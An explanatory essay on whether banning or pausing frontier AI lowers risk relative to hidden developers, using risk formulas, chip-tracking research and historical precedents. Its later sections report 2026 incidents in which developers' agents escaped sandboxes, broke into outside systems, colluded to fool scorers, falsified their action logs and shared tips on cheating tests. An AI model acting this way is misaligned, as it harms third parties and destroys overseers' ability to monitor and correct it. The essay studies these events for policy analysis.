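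Proposals differ widely on how much training compute to allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international agreements, four of which specify a limit. The strictest, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. It would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the threshold. The two loosest plans set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, so a company with a licence could train a model with twice the compute of Grok 4.

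Limits on data centre construction are even cruder. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop companies from building new data centres until Congress passes safeguards, but they could keep training models in existing ones.

Ordinary regulation, such as mandatory testing, incident reports and audits, gives a company little reason to go underground, because hiding would lose it its customers, its investors and the protection of the courts. A regulated company is more likely to conceal a bad test result, keep a model for its own use or move its headquarters. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes a ban on superintelligence, recommends audits and incident monitoring instead.

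Weak regulation can still favour careless developers. *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 post about pauses and safety policies, warns that a law with too many loopholes works like an "honor system". People who worry about the risks might leave the field, while less worried people exploit the loopholes. Belrose fears the same selection for careless developers, but here it happens in public, where a government can see it and change the law. The slogan about outlaws is therefore a serious argument against a total ban but a poor one against safety tests.

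### How likely would hidden success have to be?

Even a ban that drives some research underground can reduce the overall risk. Let *c* and *u* again be the chances of catastrophe from the companies and from a hidden group, and let *q* be the hidden group's chance of success under a total ban. The companies build nothing, so the remaining risk is *q* × *u*. The ban lowers the risk only if

*q* < *c*/*u*.

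With the same invented figures of 10% and 50%, a ban lowers the risk if the chance of hidden success is below 20%. At exactly 20%, the risk is 10% with or without the ban.

Much of the disagreement about enforcement comes from disagreement about how dangerous the companies' AI would be, so two people could agree about how well police and inspectors would perform and still disagree about a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever builds it. For them *c* and *u* are both close to 100%, so a ban is worth trying unless it is nearly certain to fail. Belrose thinks researchers are making good progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Someone who shares her optimism might put *c* at 1%. With *u* still at 50%, a ban would then be harmful if the chance of someone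 secretly building the AI anyway were above 2%.

The formula treats the ban as permanent and assumes that nobody learns anything while it lasts. Most proposals would instead let companies resume once they can show that their systems are safe. If *p* is the risk when they resume, the overall risk is *q* × *u* + (1 − *q*) × *p*, and the pause reduces it only if

*q* < (*c* − *p*)/(*u* − *p*).

This is a harder test, because the companies still pose some risk when they start again. A hidden group can also try every year. If its chance of success is *h* each year, its chance of succeeding within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. In the table, *c* is still 10%, *u* is still 50%, and *h* is 1%.

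| Companies' risk after the pause | Highest acceptable chance of hidden success | Longest pause that still lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4.8% | about 5 years |
| 5% | 11% | about 12 years |
| 2% | 17% | about 18 years |
| 0% (or they never resume) | 20% | about 22 years |

A pause fails the test, however short it is, if nobody learns anything useful during it, and Belrose expects roughly that outcome. She argues that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had no capable general system to experiment on and achieved very little. She also points out that chips would keep improving during a pause. If their price-performance doubles every two and a half years, it rises sixteenfold in a decade, and companies might make a sudden, dangerous leap when the pause ends. If she is right, *p* could be higher than *c*, and the pause would do harm even if no hidden group existed.

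Her argument about research has weakened since 2023. She feared that a pause would leave researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4 to study, but a pause today would leave them with far more capable models. Her point about hardware still applies to any pause that doesn't limit chip production.

The chance that a hidden project succeeds in a given year would rise as algorithms improved, and fall as inspectors gained experience and unregistered chips wore out. Unless that chance fell to almost zero, a permanent ban would eventually fail.

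A ban would also delay any benefits from the technology. In ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), Castro lists faster medical breakthroughs, higher productivity and lower costs for families. To include these benefits in the formula, people would have to decide how much extra risk they would accept for them. If they would accept three percentage points, the ban has to keep *q* below 14% instead of 20%. The loss grows the longer a ban lasts, and Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that governments would probably extend a temporary moratorium by default.

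In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that a long delay would reduce the danger from AI but prolong the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which powerful AI might help prevent. He thinks this tradeoff justifies a delay of decades but not of centuries.

### Could inspectors find a hidden data centre?

The value of *q* depends partly on whether anyone can find the chips. Epoch AI's public catalogue covers only large, visible sites and gives locations for about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch's researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, though not always to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to many small, innocent owners. A state that somehow gathered them all could repeat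 Grok 4's training run in about two weeks.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most sites with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100 chips (about 10 megawatts), provided that nobody is trying to hide them. Detection gets much worse below that size. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they consider the upper end difficult to conceal.

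The analysis presents these figures as uncertain. The 10,000-chip limit rests on a single study of satellite images, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed four smaller ones because of their size. Nobody has studied deliberate concealment in much depth. Intelligence agencies may do better than researchers who use public data, but outsiders can't check. The analysis also leaves out legal and political obstacles, which could defeat an inspection system before the technical limits do.

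A site with 10,000 chips would be almost as large as xAI's in Atlanta, and few criminal groups could afford one. A government is much more likely to own such a site, and it could also obstruct inspectors on its own territory.

Tracking chips from the factory avoids some of these problems. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. If inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, they would have to search for hidden stocks only once, at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such tracking technically feasible today. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

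The most confident estimates come from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026. The United States and China agree in the scenario to open their data centres to each other's auditors. According to Alexander, who helped write parts of it, the forecasters estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an AI that could rapidly improve itself.

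That estimate deserves some caution. 1.5% of today's stock would be about 300,000 chips, less than a third of the number that Koopmanschap and Barten think might remain unaccounted for. Participants in the discussion *Additional research for Plan A* mention a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for detection. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* calls the scenario's model of covert projects a "current best guess". The decade also depends on keeping new algorithms from the hidden project. Alexander accepts that once a dangerous system can be trained on the kind of computer a university owns, no agreement between distrustful countries could work.

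Secret research is much harder to find than secret data centres. Scher cites an analysis of the new techniques behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had tested about half of those techniques with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But some of the most important techniques behave differently at large scale, so a hidden team would eventually need to run larger experiments, which are easier to detect.

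Inspectors would therefore have to watch people as well as machines. Scher thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which makes this more practical than it sounds. He lists 28 possible measures, including interviews, search warrants, resident auditors and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Some of the other measures are not ready to use.

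Most of this research comes from people who want some kind of halt, but even they report clear limits. Their work suggests that a treaty with committed members could stop a secret project on the scale of today's largest data centres. It gives much less reason to expect that anyone would notice a few talented people with a small cluster, though such a group would need either a long time or an extraordinary discovery to succeed.

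### What happened to earlier bans

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most alarming precedent. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments did not understand the scale of the programme until the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

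The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a large state can hide a huge violation for many years. It does not show that the ban drove the work underground, because the programme was secret long before the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The convention also had no inspectors, so the case is a poor guide to a treaty with audits and tracked chips. A very large data centre is also harder to disguise than a weapons laboratory, which can look like a vaccine factory. Small-scale work on algorithms is closer to the Soviet case, because satellites can detect little of it.

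Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons have been more successful. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) lists the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and five treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of whole regions. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today, and no terrorist or criminal group has built one. These efforts have sometimes failed, even with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at work. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it belonged to the NPT, and North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

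*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) offers rough numbers for the remaining risk. Its model assumes that each of ten countries has a 0.5% chance of starting a secret weapons programme in any year, and it cites IAEA assessments that put the chance of detection at about 90%. Together these imply roughly a 0.5% chance each year of an undetected attempt. If hidden AI projects succeeded at that rate, the cumulative risk under a permanent ban would stay below the 20% break-even point for about 44 years.

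There are good reasons to expect controls on AI to have a worse record than controls on nuclear weapons. Weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, while millions of AI chips are in legal civilian use. AI models, unlike bombs, can also be copied by downloading a file. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five leading nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas under a ban on powerful AI the leading countries would have to give up the most. AI may be easier to control in one respect, because so few companies can make the chips.

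Human cloning is the most encouraging comparison for restricting AI companies. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, many countries outlawed the cloning of human babies. The United States never passed a federal ban, and the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, yet there is still no confirmed human clone. Clonaid, a company outside the scientific mainstream with links to the Raëlian religious movement, had announced that it would ignore the taboo. In 2002 it claimed to have produced a human clone, but it never offered proof, and as far as anyone knows it did not succeed.

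A related ban, on creating gene-edited babies, failed to stop one scientist. In 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. His work had required only a small team and ordinary laboratory equipment, and it became public because he wanted credit for it.

Cloning also offered little money or military advantage to anyone tempted to break the rules, and most people found it repellent, whereas powerful AI could give its owner both wealth and military strength. A ban on cloning could still work despite an occasional violation, because an illegal clone would have had almost no effect on the rest of the world. With powerful AI, a single secret success might cause the catastrophe that supporters of a ban are trying to prevent.

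## Is a leading company safer than a hidden group?

The case for letting a company build powerful AI first depends on *u*, the chance of catastrophe if a hidden group succeeds, being well above *c*, the chance if the company does. Nobody has measured either. People who believe the gap is wide usually point to things a company has and a hidden group lacks, such as safety researchers, guarded data centres, fear of lawsuits and staff who can talk to journalists. A company has some of these because it is large, and others because it is legal or visible to outsiders. A secret state programme would also be large, but would escape most outside scrutiny.

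### Where a company's advantages come from

| What could make a difference | Why a company may do better | Would a secret state programme share the advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Motives | It is legal and needs customers | Partly |
| Safety staff and budget | It is large | Yes |
| Security against theft | It is large, though being visible attracts thieves | Yes |
| Law and liability | It is legal, and visible enough to sue | Hardly |
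| Outside testing | It is legal and visible | Only from officials with security clearance |
| Employees who can object or leave | It is legal | Hardly |

A company's motives differ more clearly from a terrorist cell's than from those of other hidden groups. A firm that sells AI to banks and hospitals loses business if its products hurt people, while a terrorist might build AI in order to hurt them. A laboratory that went underground after a ban could have the same goals as before. Officials in a secret programme might want military strength badly enough to accept accidents that would ruin a business.

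Preventing loss of control depends more on money than on good motives. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI now devotes a "low double-digit percentage" of its compute to alignment. The company was also spending more than $500,000 a day, and using about 7,000 chips, to search its records for misbehaviour by its agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own by running programs and using the web. A year of that search would cost over $180 million, about three times the price of a 1,000-chip cluster that a hidden group might use to train its model. OpenAI supplied the spending figures while it was defending its record, but no plausible underground group could spend nearly that much, though a government could.

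A large company has more money to spend on good security than a hidden group, but thieves already know where to find the company and would first have to learn that the group exists. OpenAI's technical report on an incident in July 2026 gives some reason to doubt the companies' defences, because the company's own agents gained administrator access to parts of its internal cloud systems. The agents started from inside, so the incident does not show that an outsider could have stolen a model, but OpenAI expects attackers to start using groups of agents in the same way. A state can add counter-intelligence officers to a company's precautions, but even that may fail, as it did when Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb from scientists inside the Manhattan Project.

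Courts can make a company pay for the harm it does, but only up to what it owns. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls a firm "judgment-proof" if its assets would not cover its potential liabilities. If an accident would cost the world $10 trillion and the company is worth $1 trillion, the company would pay at most a tenth of the cost, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident. He argues that market pressure does least to prevent catastrophes that harm people other than the firm's customers. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, recommends compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks, preferably through a specialised insurer that would monitor the developers.

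Liability gives a leading company a strong safety advantage over a hidden group for ordinary accidents, but a weak one for the worst accidents. It doesn't restrain a group that nobody can identify, although its members may fear prison. A secret programme usually has its government's permission, and officials can classify the evidence.

Employees of a company can also resign and explain why. In an opinion article for the Indian Express, Sharma and Monalisa describe how Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of his warning. A member of an illegal laboratory who gave the same warning would be confessing to a crime, and a government scientist could go to prison for revealing secrets. But a company loses a cautious employee when someone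 like Coxon resigns, and Sharma and Monalisa argue that the public should not have to rely on such people to learn that something is wrong.

Outside testing mostly depends on the company's consent. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing frontier risks in 2025, and notes that most such measures remain voluntary. It also finds that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A hidden group could run many of the same tests on its own models, but it could not invite outsiders to check the results.

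### What the law requires

Operating legally makes a company safer only if the law requires it to take safety measures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about as much as OpenAI was spending every two days on its search for misbehaving agents.

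SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. The plan it requires must address the risks of internal use, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of how they assess those risks. The duty to report incidents is narrower. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

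New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so it should cover internal models in much the same way, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no American law required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had taken over the wiki. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover such events.

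The EU AI Act is stricter about incidents. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. According to Nolan, they have 15 days to report an incident, or two days in the most severe cases. These duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so it is unclear whether they cover a prototype that never leaves the company. OpenAI nevertheless sent the Commission a report about the wiki, though the Commission would not say when the report arrived.

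An underground group would ignore all these laws. A secret state programme might not need to break them, since the EU Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 agents belonging to several leading companies broke into other organisations' computers without their developers' knowledge.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the developer told the victims | When the public learned | Who made it public |
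|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australian government |
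| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May | Late July | No date given | 18 September | Wall Street Journal, then Google |

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit security flaws with some safeguards switched off. Agents in supposedly sealed environments reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face stopped the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, and three days later it found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

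Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI overlooked or failed to act on before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server. It shut the server down, made some repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

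OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had breached three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

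The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company before it stopped. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, and cautions that three cases are too few to show that newer models behave better.

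Google's breaches happened during the same series of tests by Irregular. Google confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal reported them, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. By then it was one of the few leading developers that had not disclosed a security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google said Gemini stopped each time it recognised a real company. Google had told the companies, but saw no need for a public statement because the model had done no damage (Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, relaying the Guardian).

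An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. The agent found a way in. Ministers called the impact minor, and OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names but no patient records (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

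Most of the controversy was about the delay. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, but waited another four weeks to email an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why government systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not reported it.

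OpenAI was less forthcoming about DseWiki, a little-used German programming site. Over about two months, AI agents edited its pages more than 15,000 times, sharing advice on cheating in tests and hiding their behaviour. OpenAI did not confirm that its agents were involved until Reuters had published the story. Nolan reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents.

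### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

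METR also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's report describes them as looking for the answers to the test, but METR found that they had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records that the investigators checked contained small successful falsifications, which is worrying because developers use these records to monitor their agents.

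The investigation had serious limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July, so they did not study the earlier training incidents or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They had to delegate much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents because there was so much material. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, although METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the report notes this.

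METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that some of its drafting and redaction decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators again. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the companies' goodwill for access. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges a conflict of interest involving Anthropic, because a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works there and is married to the company's president. Such a tie would matter more for METR's planned review of Anthropic's incidents than for its work on OpenAI's.

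The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data. A secret state programme could give a separate government inspectorate that kind of access, but the public would have to trust both the programme and the inspectorate.

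### How much is disclosure worth?

Critics of the companies can fairly say that these incidents disprove the idea that developers are careful and have their AI under control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI took a week to realise its agents had broken into another company. The other developers took longer. The problem has not been fixed, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) says that companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments.

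OpenAI's size made the Hugging Face attack worse, but also easier to investigate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR found that together they achieved things that none could have managed alone. A group with a thousandth of OpenAI's compute might have launched a few dozen. Such a group could have fewer accidents of this kind because it runs fewer agents, though it would also have fewer people to notice any that happened.

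On the other hand, one disclosure led to many more. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI recognise its own part in the attack, and OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records. By the end of July, Irregular had told other developers about breaches during its tests. OpenAI then reviewed billions of agent runs, found the Medicare breach and notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. This would almost certainly not have happened if the first attacker had belonged to a criminal group, which would have had good reason to delete its records and none to disclose the attack.

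The companies also changed how they work. OpenAI shut down the family of models most responsible for the attack, restricted its test systems' access to the internet and began monitoring its agents' written reasoning more closely. Anthropic temporarily halted training, then tightened security and reorganised some of its work (OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026)). OpenAI promised rules for disclosing incidents, and the Australian government is considering making disclosure compulsory. Nobody outside the companies can yet say how well the technical changes work.

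The incidents suggest that a catastrophe at a leading company is more likely than its safety plans imply, but they give no reason to think that a hidden group would do better. Suppose someone responds by raising *c* from 10% to 20% and leaving *u* at 50%. The company is still safer than the hidden group, but the case for a permanent ban is stronger, because a ban would now lower the overall risk as long as the chance of hidden success stayed below 40%, rather than 20%.

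Disclosure also helps only if people survive the accident and have time to learn from it. Nobody has reported any deaths from the 2026 incidents. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. If the first serious loss of control is irreversible, a company's greater openness afterwards won't help, and any advantage it has will depend on the precautions it took beforehand. Such precautions failed in 2026 against much weaker systems than the ones at issue.

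Much of the company's advantage therefore depends on rules that make it report accidents and let investigators in. Google's silence, and OpenAI's silence about the wiki, show how much a company can withhold when disclosure is voluntary. Someone who trusts companies because they answer to the law has a reason to support audits and reporting duties, since companies exempt from these would lose part of their safety advantage over a hidden group.

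### Why hidden groups have no comparable record

No one can compare these incidents with accidents in underground AI labs. There may be no such labs near the frontier, because the cost is so high. If there are, outsiders would learn of an accident only if a victim traced it back to the lab, a member defected or the police raided the building.

The absence of reports is weak evidence of how often such accidents happen. Suppose hidden groups had suffered 20 serious accidents, and each had a 2% chance of becoming known. The chance that the public would have heard of none is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. People would therefore expect to see a clean record whether hidden groups were careful or reckless. Companies, by contrast, can look less safe because they test their models. Three of the four cases in the table happened during tests of dangerous abilities, so a developer that skipped those tests would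 have looked safer while knowing less about its models.

The nearest historical comparison is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which the Russian government admitted only 13 years after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. OpenAI's Medicare breach became public after 97 days. The comparison favours the company, but it rests on one secret programme in a dictatorship and one minor breach by a firm that expected its agents' activity to come to light. It also leaves out secret programmes whose accidents nobody has discovered.

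An escaped AI agent might be harder for a hidden project to conceal than a laboratory leak, because an agent that breaks into other people's computers leaves evidence there. Hugging Face caught the attack before anyone at OpenAI knew about it, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their records. They might have traced a hidden group the same way. But two of Anthropic's victims noticed nothing until the company told them, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI.

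Without a record, *u* can only be estimated by reasoning about a group's circumstances, so the estimate depends on the group. Terrorists who want to cause harm are plainly worse than a company if the danger is misuse. A laboratory that defied a ban would have less money than a company, no outside checks and staff selected for their willingness to take risks, so it would probably be worse at preventing loss of control. A rich state programme is the hardest to judge. It could afford better security and as many safety researchers as any firm, and it would have no customers to please, but its leaders could hide an accident for years.

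## What if the leading company itself develops AI in secret?

A leading company can hide almost as much from the public as a secret state programme can, often without breaking any law. Outsiders rarely learn what its best systems can do until it chooses to tell them.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that built it. The system is already doing useful work, often with fewer safeguards than a product would have. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model edit experimental code or start training runs. Users, journalists, rivals and academics find out what a model does when a company sells it, but not when the company keeps it internal. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power plants, which have government inspectors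 on site, and with drug companies, which must send regulators their trial plans before testing begins.

### Why the best system may be months ahead

Before releasing a new model, companies need time to test it, add safeguards and find enough chips to serve customers. They may also wait longer because a model that helps researchers build the next one is worth more if rivals don't have it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that such incentives could quickly increase the number of systems that companies use only internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite Anthropic's statement that its Mythos Preview model made staff about four times as productive on average. That wouldn't make research four times as fast, because experiments still have to wait for chips, but it would be a large advantage to keep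 from competitors.

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, guessed in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the public typically hears of a new capability three to nine months after it exists. The open-weight models that a hidden group can download trail the best public models by perhaps six to eight months. If Kokotajlo is right, they trail the best internal models by roughly 9 to 17 months. The gap in capability could also grow while the gap in months stays the same. If AI doubled the speed of research, a six-month delay would hide as much progress as a year did before.

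OpenAI's announcements about mathematics occasionally show outsiders what its unreleased models can do. In July 2025 one such model scored 35 out of 42 on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal, but OpenAI withheld the details of how it worked (The Decoder, *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*). On 1 August 2026 Willison (2026) described ten research results from what OpenAI called "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a month later.

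Within days of that release, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem, nearly 90 years old, is whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Later in September OpenAI said that an internal model had settled more than 100 other open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by what its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls an "internal frontier model".

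The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results each took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking, and that OpenAI gave no release date for the model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI did not name the model or publish its prompts. OpenAI still had not released the model in late November, eleven weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

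Publishing the manuscripts let others check them. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. The company has been less open about a later result on Yang–Mills theory in physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists reviews it.

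Mathematics is an easy subject to be open about, because anyone with the training can check a proof without using the model that wrote it. Outsiders can learn little from the 722 manuscripts about how well the model can break into computers, improve other AI systems or mislead the people who test it.

Some of the companies' staff worry about those abilities. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described a dangerous and widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which summarises her report, the unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones, and some bypass safety restrictions to earn higher scores in training or give misleading explanations of their reasoning. The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't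 test the models, so it is hard to know how common this behaviour is.

The companies' replies do little to ease the worry. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), OpenAI had already disclosed that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model got past its network restrictions. Keeping a model unreleased therefore protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but not from what the model itself does inside the company.

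### Why Kokotajlo thinks secrecy would be dangerous

Kokotajlo thinks there is a good chance that somebody will train AGI before the end of the decade. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He predicts that at first only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff would know. He expects them to keep the secret for longer than usual while using the system to build stronger ones, because publicity could cause a backlash, spur rivals or get the project shut down. He points out that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing its funding.

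He expects the leaders to tell the White House, even if their intentions are bad. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, but one who already supported it would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. The government would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, since any of them might leak.

A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the system was aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. They would be in a hurry and would want to believe they had not been taking huge risks. Some alignment failures are easy to correct once people notice them, but others lead the system to hide the problem or prevent anyone from fixing it. Kokotajlo expects rushed and largely automated development to produce at least a few failures of the second kind. He thinks one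 could be enough for a catastrophe if the system is more capable than its developers and has access to everything they use.

He compares AI developers unfavourably with rocket engineers. SpaceX can simulate a launch using well-understood physics, yet its Starship rockets kept blowing up. After each failure, the engineers corrected their simulations and tried again. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what goals a system will acquire in training and no reliable way to measure those goals afterwards, and they may not get to try again if the system resists correction.

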